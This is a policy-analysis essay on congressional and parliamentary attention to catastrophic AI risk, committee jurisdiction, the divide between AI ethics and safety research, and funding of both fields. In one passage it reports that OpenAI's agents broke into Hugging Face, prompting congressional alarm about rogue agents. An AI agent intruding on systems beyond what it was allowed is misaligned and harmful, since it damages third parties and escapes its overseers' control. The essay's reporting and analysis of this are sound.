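Orpheus emailed technology staff across Congress, expecting some to dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, but most had no firm opinion. Some could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and a few were already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. They all had many other priorities, though, and were often glad that someone else was thinking about the problem. They often didn't expect their own member of Congress to take it up.

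In about 10% of offices, staff said their member was considering introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's bill. This figure may cover legislation on AI in general, not just extinction risk, since staff also asked about deepfakes and competition with China. Orpheus counted only about four people who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill.

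Many staff asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation. Orpheus had a proposal for licensing advanced AI, but it was part of a comment of more than 20 pages that Orpheus had submitted to a federal agency. An aide can show a short bill to her boss and start looking for co-sponsors, but she has to turn a policy paper into a bill herself, on a subject she hasn't had time to learn. Orpheus later wished it had started the meetings with a bill and a one-page summary.

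There are good reasons to discount the friendly reception. The staff who answered the email were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and Orpheus notes that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors. Orpheus also tended to mention loss of control within a longer list of threats, so some staff may have had threats milder than extinction in mind when they agreed. Most of the staff were legislative assistants or correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff.

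But these biases make the reported lack of plans more convincing. If even the interested and polite staff didn't intend to work on catastrophic risk, those who ignored the email probably didn't either.

Later visitors to Congress found that many offices still knew little about AI policy. In December 2024, an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver met at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which is mainly about Britain, quotes this account.

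### A hundred signatures in Westminster

Leticia García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 first briefings to British parliamentarians and their teams. Only 14 of these were with staff alone, so her account is better evidence about politicians than about their staff.

García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British MPs typically employ three to five people, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have no staff. Staff often told her they wanted to know more about AI but lacked the time.

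One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do, complaining that they would otherwise go home "very aware" but with no idea of the next step. García Martínez contrasts superintelligence with a poor local bus service. An MP who hears that constituents can't get to work by bus knows whom to call, and the constituents will notice if the service improves.

ControlAI did give politicians something to do. It asked them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Staff and MPs warned the group that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". About one in three of the lawmakers in the first 70 briefings signed anyway, and by February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters. After the first 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and new signatures became easier to get.

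This is a much better result than the staff had predicted, and a signature is harder to dismiss as politeness than a pleasant conversation is. But an office can sign in a few minutes without dropping other work. A later Commons amendment to create legal powers over catastrophic AI risk had 11 co-sponsors, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Many of the campaign's supporters sit in the Lords or the devolved legislatures and couldn't have sponsored it, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate how many supporters dropped out, though they do suggest that it is easier to get legislators to express concern publicly than to get them to do legislative work.

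### What civil servants said

The best evidence from inside government predates ChatGPT. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose jobs covered AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The researchers then grouped what people said into themes.

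The interviewees were as pessimistic about governments' readiness as AI risk experts are. One who wrote AI policy didn't know what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. Several thought governments would act only after a disaster, and one, speaking in late 2019, expected the world to take pandemic preparation seriously only once it was too late.

Officials and experts mostly blamed the incentives of the job for the neglect of distant risks. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget-holders treat emergencies as unpredictable events outside normal business. An official with United Nations experience said that international civil servants respond to instructions from member states, to the news and to rival agencies competing for money. None of these pushes them to work on a disaster that might happen in twenty years.

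Vocabulary was also a problem. When a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know what that means and what return it will get. One interviewee thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. The change matters because budget officials already know how to handle requests to mitigate a risk.

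Nathan and Hyams also describe what they call a problem-solving mindset. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked a British research official about threats from future technology, and the official soon turned to lessons from the pandemic response that the government could already apply. Interviewees who dealt with specific problems every day seemed especially likely to do this. This habit is useful in an official, but it steers attention towards problems that existing practices can handle.

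Nathan and Hyams concluded that lawmakers often neglect catastrophic risk almost by accident. One interviewee compared their workload to that of a single parent with three jobs. A small push can therefore have a large effect. Another interviewee had persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on one catastrophic risk. He said the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

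Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people, too few to represent the policy world, and they don't claim otherwise. They found the interviewees through trusted contacts who then suggested others, which probably favoured people who already took catastrophic risk seriously. The sample also mixes officials with outsiders. But the interviewees weren't reacting to a campaigner's pitch, and they still described many of the obstacles that Orpheus and García Martínez met.

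A legislative aide can take up an issue simply because her boss finds it interesting. Agency staff have less freedom because they must stay within their mandate and budget.

### Two problems on one desk

These pressures combine in the case of a hypothetical House aide who covers health, technology and veterans' issues. On Monday a woman in the district calls because her father's Medicare plan has stopped paying for his nursing care, apparently after software predicted that he should have recovered. On Tuesday an advocate tells the aide that next year's AI models might help someone make a pathogen.

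The office can act on the first problem that afternoon. Medicare patients already have a right to appeal, so a caseworker can help the family file and ask the Medicare agency what happened. If three more families call, the aide can show her boss a pattern. The member can also co-sponsor the existing bill on AI denials by Medicare plans, so the office doesn't need to draft one.

Congressional caseworkers don't handle the risk of an AI-enabled pathogen. No federal statute requires developers to test a model for this risk before releasing it, so a letter to an agency wouldn't achieve much. In 2023, a congressional aide concerned about the risk would have had to write a proposal from scratch. In late 2026, she could suggest that her boss co-sponsor the FRONTIER Act, but the office can do little to advance the bill unless her boss sits on a committee with jurisdiction over it.

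House members face voters every two years, which gives their staff a reason to choose work with results that voters will notice before the next election. If a member's office helps a father get his care back by the autumn, his family will remember, but nobody, including the member, will ever know if a testing law prevents a pandemic in 2034.

At no point has the aide had to decide that a denied claim is worse than a pandemic.

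Lack of time explains less about staff priorities than it first seems to, because it also holds back new laws on everyday harm. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, list bills on deceptive AI in elections, personal data and safeguards for high-risk AI systems that failed in the Senate when Democrats last controlled it, despite support from both parties. Lack of time makes staff reluctant to start anything new, so it favours everyday harm only because the statutes and enforcement offices for it existed before the software did.

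State legislatures may be easier to influence than Congress. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in April 2026 that the company was promoting its economic policies in the states because the policies had a better chance there, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. Lehane is a lobbyist describing his own strategy, but California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not.

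### Eight committees for one bill

In Congress, the committee system makes it even harder to take up a new subject. A committee's chair sets its agenda and decides which bills reach a vote, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. A bill that touches several committees' subjects can need the cooperation of several chairs, who each have other priorities.

Saxena reported that the draft Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees. It covered safety rules, cybersecurity, research funding, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes. The sponsors therefore divided most of it into 11 bills, sorted by committee. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and had not received a hearing by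 mid-September.

Splitting the draft made sense because it kept a dispute over one part from delaying the rest. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. But the split also let Congress make progress on AI without addressing catastrophic risk, and members who wanted something to show voters could point to the research and training bills.

Several senators want a select committee on AI, a special panel with members from across the chamber. Senator Ben Ray Luján wrote to Senate leaders in September that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that it crosses subjects including biotechnology, energy, financial markets and the workforce (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

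Leaders of the existing committees are less keen. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. To protect their jurisdictions, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a panel. House Democrats avoided this problem when they set up their own AI commission in December 2025 by making the party's top members on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees ex officio co-chairs, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025).

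Cruz defended his committee, but he said in the same interview that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Not all supporters of a panel worry about extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior House Democrat who dismissed the warning Jacob Coxon gave on leaving Anthropic. The lawmaker still liked the idea of a panel, because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to spend time learning about AI when a panel could do that for them.

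A panel might achieve less than either side expects, because bills would still go to the same committee chairs. Luján's version would hold hearings and recommend policy alongside the existing committees. Senator Chris Van Hollen's joint committee of both chambers wouldn't take over legislative responsibilities either, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. It would, however, save staff time and build expertise.

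Those chairs are busy too. FedScoop reported in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* that Zoe Lofgren, who is due to lead the House Science Committee, plans to investigate the Trump administration's research cuts and to work on quantum technology, fusion and AI.

### Why Congress moved in 2026

If the institutions are this resistant, we need to explain why interest rose suddenly in 2026. Offices added few staff that year, and the election calendar and committee system didn't change.

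Two of the members behind the main House bills had sounded doubtful about the danger of advanced AI two years earlier. In 2023, Ted Lieu said that cutting-edge AI "freaked" him out. By 2024, he wouldn't legislate without knowing "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop", according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. After months of talks with IBM and its allies, Obernolte reported that more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were dangerous. In July 2026, Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act.

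By then Lieu could answer his own question, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Staff know how to handle an incident with a date, a named company and a victim. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and set a deadline for answers, LaCasse reported. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their existing bill to evaluate AI systems, arguing that the hacking had ended any doubt about what rogue agents could do. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported the letter and noted that when the parties cooperate now, it is usually in response to a crisis.

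Congress also encountered the danger through cybersecurity, a subject it already handled. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the staff of a House committee separate classified briefings on models that could find security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Staff could see why this mattered to banks and power companies without needing a theory of superintelligence.

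Without an incident to focus on, members' worries about AI had been scattered, which would have made it hard for staff to choose one bill to write. At a House roundtable the same month, one member asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography and a third about AI that might refuse to let soldiers kill, according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

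Voters then began raising the subject themselves. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, in the Hindustan Times, describes two parents approaching Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game in September to ask about AI. Lau and colleagues reported that more than half of voters in a November exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two, so some of these voters may have cared mainly about their electricity bills. But a member who had ignored extinction risk in 2023 without political consequences now needed an answer when voters asked about AI.

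So events mostly made work on catastrophic risk fit the incentives Congress already had, although pressure from voters also changed those incentives. Industry spending has discouraged such work. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that an industry-backed political group spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law, in his primary for Congress. Other state legislators considering such a bill probably know they could face similar opposition.

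Members may simply have become more worried as the models improved, and an outside observer would see much the same thing. The best evidence that worry alone wasn't enough is that many of the staff Orpheus met were concerned in 2023 but did nothing. However, nobody has gone back to ask them what they worked on in 2026. Events can't explain everything either, because Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft before the breach. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, which must have made the subject less daunting.

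The beliefs of the people who controlled the House calendar clearly affected what the House took up. When alarm about AI peaked in September, the House had only four working days left before the election. Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson kept the recess and warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The only AI-related measure Johnson had planned for that last week was a narrow bill on data centres.

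The interest may not last. One interviewee told Nathan and Hyams that officials keep working on whatever is in front of them, so a policy area is hard to dislodge once it has its own resources. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. But House caucuses have no budget or staff of their own, so the work will fall to aides who already cover other subjects.

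## How separate the research communities are

People in AI ethics and AI safety seldom write papers together or discuss each other's arguments. This matters to government staff because an aide who also covers health and veterans' issues will probably ask an outside researcher what an AI malfunction means, and the answer may depend on the researcher's field. Three studies of publications have measured the separation. It is real, but the headline figures overstate it, partly because of how each study decided which papers belonged to which field.

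### Who writes with whom

A co-authorship analysis represents a research field as a network in which each author is a point and a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. The analyst labels each author, in this case as safety or ethics, and counts the lines that join two authors with the same label. If the two groups are about equal in size and people choose co-authors without regard to field, roughly half the lines will join authors with the same label.

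In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". Many of these papers were irrelevant, so they used a language model to select the ones mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. They labelled papers with terms from only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers with terms from both as mixed. They then labelled authors based on their papers.

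By this method, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. That figure is probably too high, because the same papers determined both the collaborations and each author's community label. If two people write a safety paper together, it counts as a collaboration and also makes both of them look more like safety authors. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, but shuffling also removes this built-in matching, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from it. A better check would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

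Another calculation in the same study avoids the problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and it labels each paper using only that paper's own words. In this calculation, 71.2% of links were between papers in the same field, compared with about half expected by chance, since there were almost as many safety papers as ethics papers. The separation is still clear, but smaller.

Just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record of safety and ethics work. This is weak evidence against a divide, because the safety keywords included words as ordinary as "testing" and the ethics keywords included "transparency".

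Roytburg and Miller found that 88.1% of the shortest routes from a safety author to an ethics author run through the best-connected 5% of people. The study's most quoted claim, that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the fields, is based on these results, which concern authors rather than papers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share of routes running through the top 5% was still 86.4%. Co-authorship networks tend to depend on a few prolific people, however those people are labeled.

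The distances between authors are also less striking than the abstract suggests. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs but only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. Within three steps, however, ethics researchers were slightly more likely to be connected to one another than to safety researchers. Part of the apparent distance between the fields therefore comes from how scattered ethics researchers are.

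### Who discusses whom

Researchers who never write together may still read and respond to each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of exchange in 3,555 papers, which they classified as ethics or safety mainly by source. The ethics papers were all those published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection of safety papers.

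A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined the concerns without really discussing the other field's arguments, 59 did both, and 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its framing.

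The scores can't show intent, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the disengagement as deliberate and the word itself suggests a refusal to talk. A paper on how to explain a rejected loan application has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. It is also hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual without a comparison, such as how often papers from two friendlier branches of computer science engage with each other. Mentions are more common than engagement, with 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referring to the other field at least once.

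The 95.4% figure is also less precise than it looks. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only weakly to moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later agreement isn't an independent check. Even so, the errors would have to be enormous for the true figure to be consistent with regular debate.

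Open hostility is rare in both fields. Only 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the safety field's framing, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume AI works better than many deployed systems do. That was about four times the rate at which safety papers rejected the ethics field's framing. Both rates are lower than the exchanges over the 2023 pause letter would suggest.

### One paper, three labels

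Suppose a paper reports that a filter meant to stop a chatbot from producing toxic text also blocks harmless sentences in African American English. The keyword method classifies the paper as mixed if its abstract mentions both "safety filters" and "racial bias". The source-based method classifies it as an ethics paper if it appeared at an ethics conference, and could classify it as a safety paper if it came from one of the 35 laboratories or researchers. Otherwise, this method might leave the paper out.

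For the third study, *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and normally counted research on social bias in language models as ethics. Oduro is the policy manager who had asked NIST to deal with bias in every working group of its AI safety institute, and she and Silva argue openly that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. But they also acknowledge that their definition of safety partly determines how research on race is classified.

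Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers that appeared in both datasets. The labels matched for 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro labeled few of the disputed safety papers as ethics and most as general machine learning or "reliability", which covers problems such as a narrow image classifier failing on unusual pictures. Much of the coauthorship gap that *Mind the Gap!* found may therefore lie between ethics researchers and technical researchers in general, which would make it weak evidence of a dispute over human extinction.

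Sorting by source can exaggerate the divide in another way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer approach that brings social science into safety research, because its meaning is still unclear. This exclusion probably removed some of the papers most likely to connect the fields.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is safety research. A definition this broad would eliminate the divide between the two communities, because a study of biased hiring software would also qualify. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that safety researchers and organisations don't tend to talk about their field this way.

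### Shared topics, different questions

Even where the two fields share a concern, such as transparency or weak governance, they often ask different questions. On transparency, ethics researchers ask whether someone rejected by an automated system gets an explanation they can use. Safety researchers more often study a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. A legislator who hears both groups call for transparency could draft two unrelated bills, one giving rejected applicants a right to reasons and the other requiring developers to monitor their models.

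Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that in governance, ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is accountable, while safety researchers concentrate on keeping systems reliable throughout their use. Both study how models perform on data unlike their training data. Safety researchers measure how much performance drops, and ethics researchers check whether the drop is worse for some groups.

The two communities agree most closely that tests may not measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks come with no definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting the word "not". Test validity would be a practical subject for joint work, since a bias audit and a test for dangerous capabilities are both useless if they measure the wrong thing.

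So far, papers that connect the fields have mostly been about values, such as whose preferences a model should follow. None of the 59 papers that engaged most constructively dealt with robustness to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. This focus on values can miss design problems like that of the toxicity filter. Even if a safety team reports that the filter blocks more abuse and an ethics team reports that it silences a minority, somebody still has to design one that handles both problems reasonably well.

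### Evidence from people and evidence from models

The two communities differ most clearly in the evidence they use. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence used in 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. A paper could count in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
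| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 200 ethics papers included an audit of a system, compared with about nine safety papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. (Catastrophic risk alone didn't count as such a harm, which lowers the safety figure.) But most papers in both fields rely on automated measurements, and about 95% of ethics papers contain no audit, so the table doesn't show that ethics researchers study people while safety researchers study machines.

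Most safety papers don't deal directly with catastrophe either. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) account for 72% of them. Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy models. Silva and Oduro find this surprising in a field whose justification is catastrophic risk. However, they left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this research appears. Little of it reaches the main conferences, and a count that included developers' own tests would be much higher.

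Safety research has grown fast even at those conferences, from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers remained between 5% and 7% of all papers as the conferences expanded.

### How the safety community judges evidence

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four places where AI safety researchers settle what to believe: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes the people involved as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might join through a reading group, choose a job on the community's advice and then follow new research on its forums.

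This lets ideas circulate quickly but makes them harder for outsiders to judge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues found the AI safety community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming a monoculture. The paper proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish enough for others to check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

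Ahmed is a critic of the field. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), she complained that the field lacked a culture of disclosure. She and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism, the movement to do the most good possible, which helped build the field. Her research also covers only this field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that comparable work on the ethics community hardly exists, so nobody knows whether ethics researchers depend on reputation any less.

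Some of these habits suit the subject, since researchers can study future disasters only through forecasts, arguments and tests of precursors. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that safety researchers try to "front-run against hypothetical harms". But people believe a forecast mainly if they trust the forecaster, and agency lawyers may never have heard of the researchers making these forecasts.

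### Which evidence an official can use

These differences may help keep officials' work divided too. This is an inference, since none of the three publication studies examined how government offices use research.

In 2019, researchers showed that a health-care algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for extra care. Such a finding is useful in a complaint or a hearing because it identifies a deployed system and the people it affects. Evaluation institutes can make better use of a laboratory test in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen, since they can repeat it on the next model.

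If this is right, each office tends to pick up the research that fits its procedures. Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers should deliberately choose tractable problems with solutions they can test.

The American institute's history counts against the inference. Researchers can use automated tests to measure a model's bias, as they do for other properties, so bias research would have suited the institute's methods, but NIST didn't take up Oduro's request. Its mandate, or the people who shaped it, apparently mattered more than the form of the evidence.

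Policy may also influence what gets researched. Researchers could study New York's hiring audits only because a law had required employers to publish them. Ethics research may also give officials less than its reputation suggests, because few papers contain an audit. One of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* said that the studies AI policy needs "are non-existent yet".

Someone could test the inference by collecting the research cited in enforcement complaints, hearing testimony and institute evaluations, and recording each item's field and type of evidence. If the type of evidence affects what gets cited, enforcement lawyers should cite audits far more often than ethics papers that only report benchmark results, and institutes should cite model tests for bias as readily as those for hacking. If the lawyers cite ethics papers of every type while the institutes ignore tests for bias,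 mandates or personal networks would be the better explanation.

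## Who pays for the work and where its careers lead

Building personal networks takes money. Donors pay for much of the AI research that reaches officials, and sometimes for the experts who explain it to them. As far as the published totals can be compared, private funders now spend several times as much on AI safety as on reducing everyday algorithmic harm. Funding is therefore a plausible cause of officials' growing interest in catastrophic risk, but its timing only partly matches the growth in that interest.

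### Who funds AI safety

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

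A commitment can cover more than one year's spending. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, will get more than $70 million over two. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately from AI (more than $150 million so far in 2026). It doesn't list policy work among the things its AI totals cover, so those totals don't show how much it spends on influencing government.

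Research funding can still influence officials indirectly. The Hugging Face breach alarmed Congress, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate it for an independent account. The largest safety funder supports Redwood, which is a reason to read the account carefully, but OpenAI had already disclosed the breach.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, both campaigns and funds other groups. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million.

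Companies and governments also pay for this work. Britain's AI Security Institute says its fund for alignment research has grown to £27 million and that it has chosen the first 60 grantees. The fund's backers include the Canadian safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The British institute therefore commissions research funded partly by a company whose models it tests.

### What the other foundations count

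In 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. The MacArthur Foundation lists its five areas as democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that members have to make grants in at least one of them. A grant to protect illustrators' copyright and a grant to fund a lawsuit over a biased tenant score could therefore both count towards the total.

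The initiative averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The foundations' pooled fund is much smaller. In May 2026 it announced $18 million, with $8 million for its first grantees and $10 million for a later open call. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology each got $500,000, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The single grant to Resolution was 20 times the size of that first round.

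| Funder | Period | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | More than $1 billion expected | The same |
| Ten foundations | November 2023 | More than $200 million | Money they were already investing in public-interest AI |
| Humanity AI | Five years from 2025 | $500 million | Members' own grants in five broad areas, plus a pooled fund |
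| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 2025 | $75.8 million | 149 grants, many of them for AI tools |

The 2023 figure of $200 million comes from an earlier group with several of the same members. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also describes it as money the members had already invested, so it would be a mistake to add it to Humanity AI's total or treat it as a response to ChatGPT. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million to a joint fund, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

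"Public-interest AI" covers much more than work on discrimination. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists grants that include $500,000 for the American Civil Liberties Union to analyse AI policy and test for discrimination online, $1 million for tools that analyse climate policy, and $600,000 for an app that advises small farmers. The last two may be excellent projects, but they don't help someone whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected.

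The funders also don't usually pay to find out whether AI systems work fairly. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) looked at Humanity AI, the McGovern Foundation and Current AI, and identified none that made independent evaluation of deployed systems a condition of funding. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that such a condition could be useful, because a funder can demand data that an outside auditor struggles to get.

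Work on racial discrimination also carries a political risk that safety research mostly avoids. The Philanthropic Initiative for Racial Equity's *From Mismatched to Derailed* describes foundations retreating from racial justice commitments after the Supreme Court's ruling against affirmative action and pressure from the Trump administration. But its grant data end in 2023, so they don't cover Trump's second term.

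Grant totals also understate the resources behind the everyday-harm agenda. Taxpayers fund the EEOC and state attorneys general, and lawyers who win a discrimination case can usually recover their fees from the employer. There is no equivalent fee award for preventing a pandemic. Civil rights organisations also have their own technology staff. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition, opened its Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023.

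The two groups of funders overlap a little. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for international meetings of scientists on reducing AI risks, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The McGovern Foundation gave $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on the risks of language models.

### Five ways into government

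Outside organizations pay for much of the AI expertise in Congress and federal agencies. Overworked offices find fellowships hard to refuse because a fellow is a specialist who costs them little or nothing.

| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Where people go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon, then the host | Horizon, with donors' money | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, for up to two years |
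| TechCongress fellowship | TechCongress, then the office | TechCongress, a non-profit | Congress, typically for a year |
| AAAS fellowship for AI experts (2023–24) | A panel, then the office | AAAS, with company support | Congress, for a year |
| Civil rights law | The agency or organisation | Taxpayers or donors | Enforcement agencies and advocacy groups |
| Technical posts at safety institutes | The institute | Taxpayers | Model testing and research |

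Horizon is the route most closely tied to AI safety money. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, mainly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was preparing to place another 35, its largest group yet, according to a job advert from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists pay of $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by the time of the review had stayed in policy or public service.

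TechCongress is older and covers more subjects. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), its founder, Travis Moore, was a House aide who felt "increasingly underwater" as technology questions came up. TechCongress has placed 140 people in 11 years, and two-thirds have moved into public service or non-profits. Its 2026 fellows advise on data privacy, export controls and energy as well as AI, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026).

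Fellows don't always get to work on the issues they came to work on. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection in 2019, but TechCongress placed her in the House speaker's office, where she helped with a bill on rural broadband and a report on digital monopolies. She later shaped AI policy at the Commerce Department.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science assembled a group of AI experts within weeks in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to pay for it. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers, interviewed on 15 August, received a job offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. She joined Senator Mark Kelly's office and developed a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers about AI, as she recounts in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026). The bill was not part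 of either the catastrophic-risk or the everyday-harm agenda, and it shows little sign that she was there to serve the industry.

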